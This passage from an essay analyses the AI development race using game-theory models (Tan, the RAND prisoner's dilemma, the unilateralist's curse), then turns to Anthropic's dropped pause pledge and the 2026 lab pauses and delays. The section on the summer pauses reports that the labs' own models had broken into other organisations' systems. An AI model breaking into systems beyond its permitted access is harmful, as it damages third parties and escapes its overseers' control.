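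The more a lab fears a disaster (the higher D is), the smaller the safety advantage it needs to see in its own system before it hurries. With D at 100, a lab that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's is 75% safe will deploy once the system is worth 6.25, half the usual threshold. With D at 1,000, a lab that thinks its system is one percentage point safer will deploy before the system is worth anything.

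This looks like the opposite of the precipice model, where fear of disaster lowers enmity and makes teams more careful. Teams in the precipice model decide how safe to make their systems, whereas Tan's players decide only when to deploy a system whose safety at any moment is fixed.

Believing its own system is safer is still not enough to justify a lab deploying first. The next table extends the calculation with q, which is not in Tan's paper. It gives the probability of a rival deployment above which a lab with an 80% safe system should deploy first, again with V at 30.

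| Loss in a disaster | Rival's system is 80% safe | Rival's system is 70% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 20% |
| 300 | 77% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 66% |

For a very large disaster, the lab should go first only if its own risk is below its rival's risk multiplied by q, the chance that the rival deploys if the lab waits. With risks of 20% for the lab and 30% for the rival, q must be above two thirds. A lab that assumes somebody will build the system anyway, and so sets q to 100%, can persuade itself to deploy when waiting would be safer.

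Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as examples of this belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals. Each may run a safer company than some competitor he has in mind, but at most one of the three companies can be safer than the other two.

The model has only two players, who lose the same amount in a disaster. Tan expects the loss to cancel out with more players too, but leaves the formal analysis for later work. A more serious limitation is that the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out the value of waiting, even though safety in the model improves with time. If another year would raise π from 80% to 90%, and D is 1,000, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 100, provided the rival waited too.

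### Racing without hostility

Competitors can end up in a race without disliking each other. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that both benefit from AGI whoever builds it. The first to finish gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. Each country chooses either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less into reducing risk. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c.

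A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 18. The next table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of c.

| Rival's pace | Baseline, c = 10 | Accelerated, c = 10 | Baseline, c = 30 | Accelerated, c = 30 |
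|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 78 | 70 | 58 |
| Accelerated | 42 | 60 | 22 | 40 |

At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would be pleased with second place. The difference between the two prizes is enough to make them race. In the precipice model this difference would count as enmity, but here the countries bear each other no ill will.

At a cost of 30, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate. But it is still an equilibrium for both to accelerate, because a country that slowed down alone would bear the full 30 anyway. This is the participation argument again, and it depends on the second country to accelerate adding no danger. If it added another 20 to the cost, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 22 by staying slow and 20 by speeding up, so both countries would keep to the baseline.

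A worse disaster makes restraint possible in the RAND report's model but not in Tan's. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The countries in the RAND report are deciding whether to start racing, while Tan's players are already racing and treat their rival's speed as fixed. A cautious lab that enters late is probably closer to Tan's case, unless it can persuade its rivals to reconsider.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Countries earn returns on their research until AGI arrives, so they may hold back if slower work earns more. Take the example with a cost of 10, and suppose each country commits to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, slow development must earn a country at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, the difference must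 be at least 8. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems near, which is also when it may matter most.

### When ten groups consider founding a lab

Even if every founder wants only to help, the ones who enter the race may be those who have most misjudged whether entering will help. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* for any project that one group can start without the consent of others.

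Suppose ten groups are each thinking about founding a lab, and a new lab would increase the risk. Each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its entry would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one enters is about 65%.

None of these groups is selfish or inclined to optimism. Their errors may cancel out on average, but if even one group overestimates the benefit of acting, that is enough for the action to go ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

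The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which groups in this position become less willing to act alone. A group could share its evidence with the others, defer to a collective decision, or ask how good the project would look if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one mathematical example, a single group should act on any estimate of the project's value above zero, but with four groups, each should act only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

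The 65% figure assumes the groups make mistakes independently. Founders of AI labs often read the same arguments and have worked together, so their mistakes are probably related. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of any mistaken entry would be 10%, but if one group entered by mistake, all ten would. The average number of mistaken entrants is one in both cases.

### What founders may know about themselves

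Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is equally valuable whoever carries it out. This assumption fits releasing rabbits better than founding a company. A lab's effect on risk depends on the skill and honesty of the people who run it, and they may know more about these than anyone else. If so, another group's decision to stay out is weak evidence that they should stay out too.

Private knowledge has to be quite accurate to overcome the problem, though. Suppose only one group in ten would reduce the risk by entering. If each group has a 90% chance of judging its own case correctly, then out of every ten groups, 0.9 helpful ones and 0.9 harmful ones enter on average, so about half of all entrants help. That share falls to about a fifth if the groups are right only 70% of the time, and rises to about two thirds if they are right 95% of the time.

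Founders may judge their own intentions well but misjudge how much their rivals will speed up or what their investors will want in five years. The value of entering the race depends on both, and founders have no special knowledge of either.

Deferring to the group may also be a poor general rule. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the precipice model, argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that institutions often limit the damage one person can do by acting alone. For example, a researcher can safely send a doubtful drug candidate forward because later trials exist to find its side effects. Market economies likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless.

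Armstrong makes an exception for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says all three apply to future AI. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but a new lab still doesn't have to show that its entry would make the world safer. The founders' own judgement is the only check, so the curse probably applies to them more than to most entrepreneurs.

### How much drift can a cautious lab afford?

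In most race models, each lab has fixed preferences, so a lab that starts with cautious preferences keeps them, though its behaviour can still change. In Polborn's model, a player that fears a catastrophe keeps its fear but loosens its restrictions to match the most reckless competitor. At a real company, the preferences may change too, as new investors, managers and staff arrive. A company that needs billions of dollars for its next model also has a reason to recruit people who care about growth.

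The second worked example gives an idea of how much drift matters. Two incumbents had a 33.3% risk. The best slow entrant, with 8% of its resources in speed, lowered this to 32.7%, while a third lab identical to the incumbents raised it to 40%. If the entrant has a probability d of ending up like the others, the expected risk is

(1 − d) × 32.7% + d × 40%.

This is below 33.3% only if d is less than about 8%. A slow entrant must be almost certain to stay slow, because its entry brings little benefit and it would do much more harm if it changed. The perfectly safe entrant with 40% of its resources in speed lowered the risk to 26.7%, so its entry would do more good than harm as long as its chance of losing its safety advantage was below 50%.

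### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known attempt to keep a lab cautious with written rules. The original 2023 version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without publicly defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had changed this part of the policy in October 2024 and that the current version set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But that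 version lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised.

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought he would, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. But Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as saying that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

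The next month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

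The precipice model predicts something very close to a pause that depends on having a lead. The earlier example, in which a vow of full safety could let a less careful team win, also gives some support to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic may therefore have dropped the promise because its circumstances changed, while its founders remained as worried about disaster as before.

But the company could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have close competitors. The promise was valuable because it seemed to apply even when keeping it would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future coordination harder between labs and with governments. He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, one of the main advocates of the change, thinks the old strategy of specific commitments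 was a mistake. He had not yet joined Anthropic when it made those commitments, so founders can't assume that their successors will feel bound by their promises.

After February 2026, competitors had less reason to believe a new pledge from Anthropic, and so less reason to slow down in response, whatever the company's motives were.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pauses were partial and temporary, but both companies lost time in a close race.

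Tan predicted that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The summer's pauses are weak evidence against that prediction. Both companies slowed some of their work after learning that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. But they soon resumed, so an incident that delays the race by a few weeks may still not change the outcome.

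The pauses are weaker evidence about whether founding a lab to be cautious makes a difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents and paused at about the same time, so shared alarm could explain both decisions. We also can't treat OpenAI as an ordinary company, because its founders had promised special care too.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence that the company has kept some of its caution. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved early training from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and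 moved technical staff to security and alignment work. It will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones.

Amodei described the delay as a precaution, said no particular safety problem had caused it, and acknowledged "costly delays". Anthropic had just acquired public shareholders, which made it an awkward time to slow down, and a company interested only in profit would probably have been less willing to. But Anthropic had been calling for an industry-wide slowdown since September and would have looked insincere if it had continued at full speed. Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely.

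Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after almost two and a half years because of competition, yet it later accepted costly delays without the promise. We don't know whether the old promise would have produced longer ones. Critics can point to the promises Anthropic weakened, and supporters to the time it gave up, but neither group can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. If Anthropic's founding sped up the whole race by more than six weeks, the latest delay hasn't made up for that, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it sped up the race.
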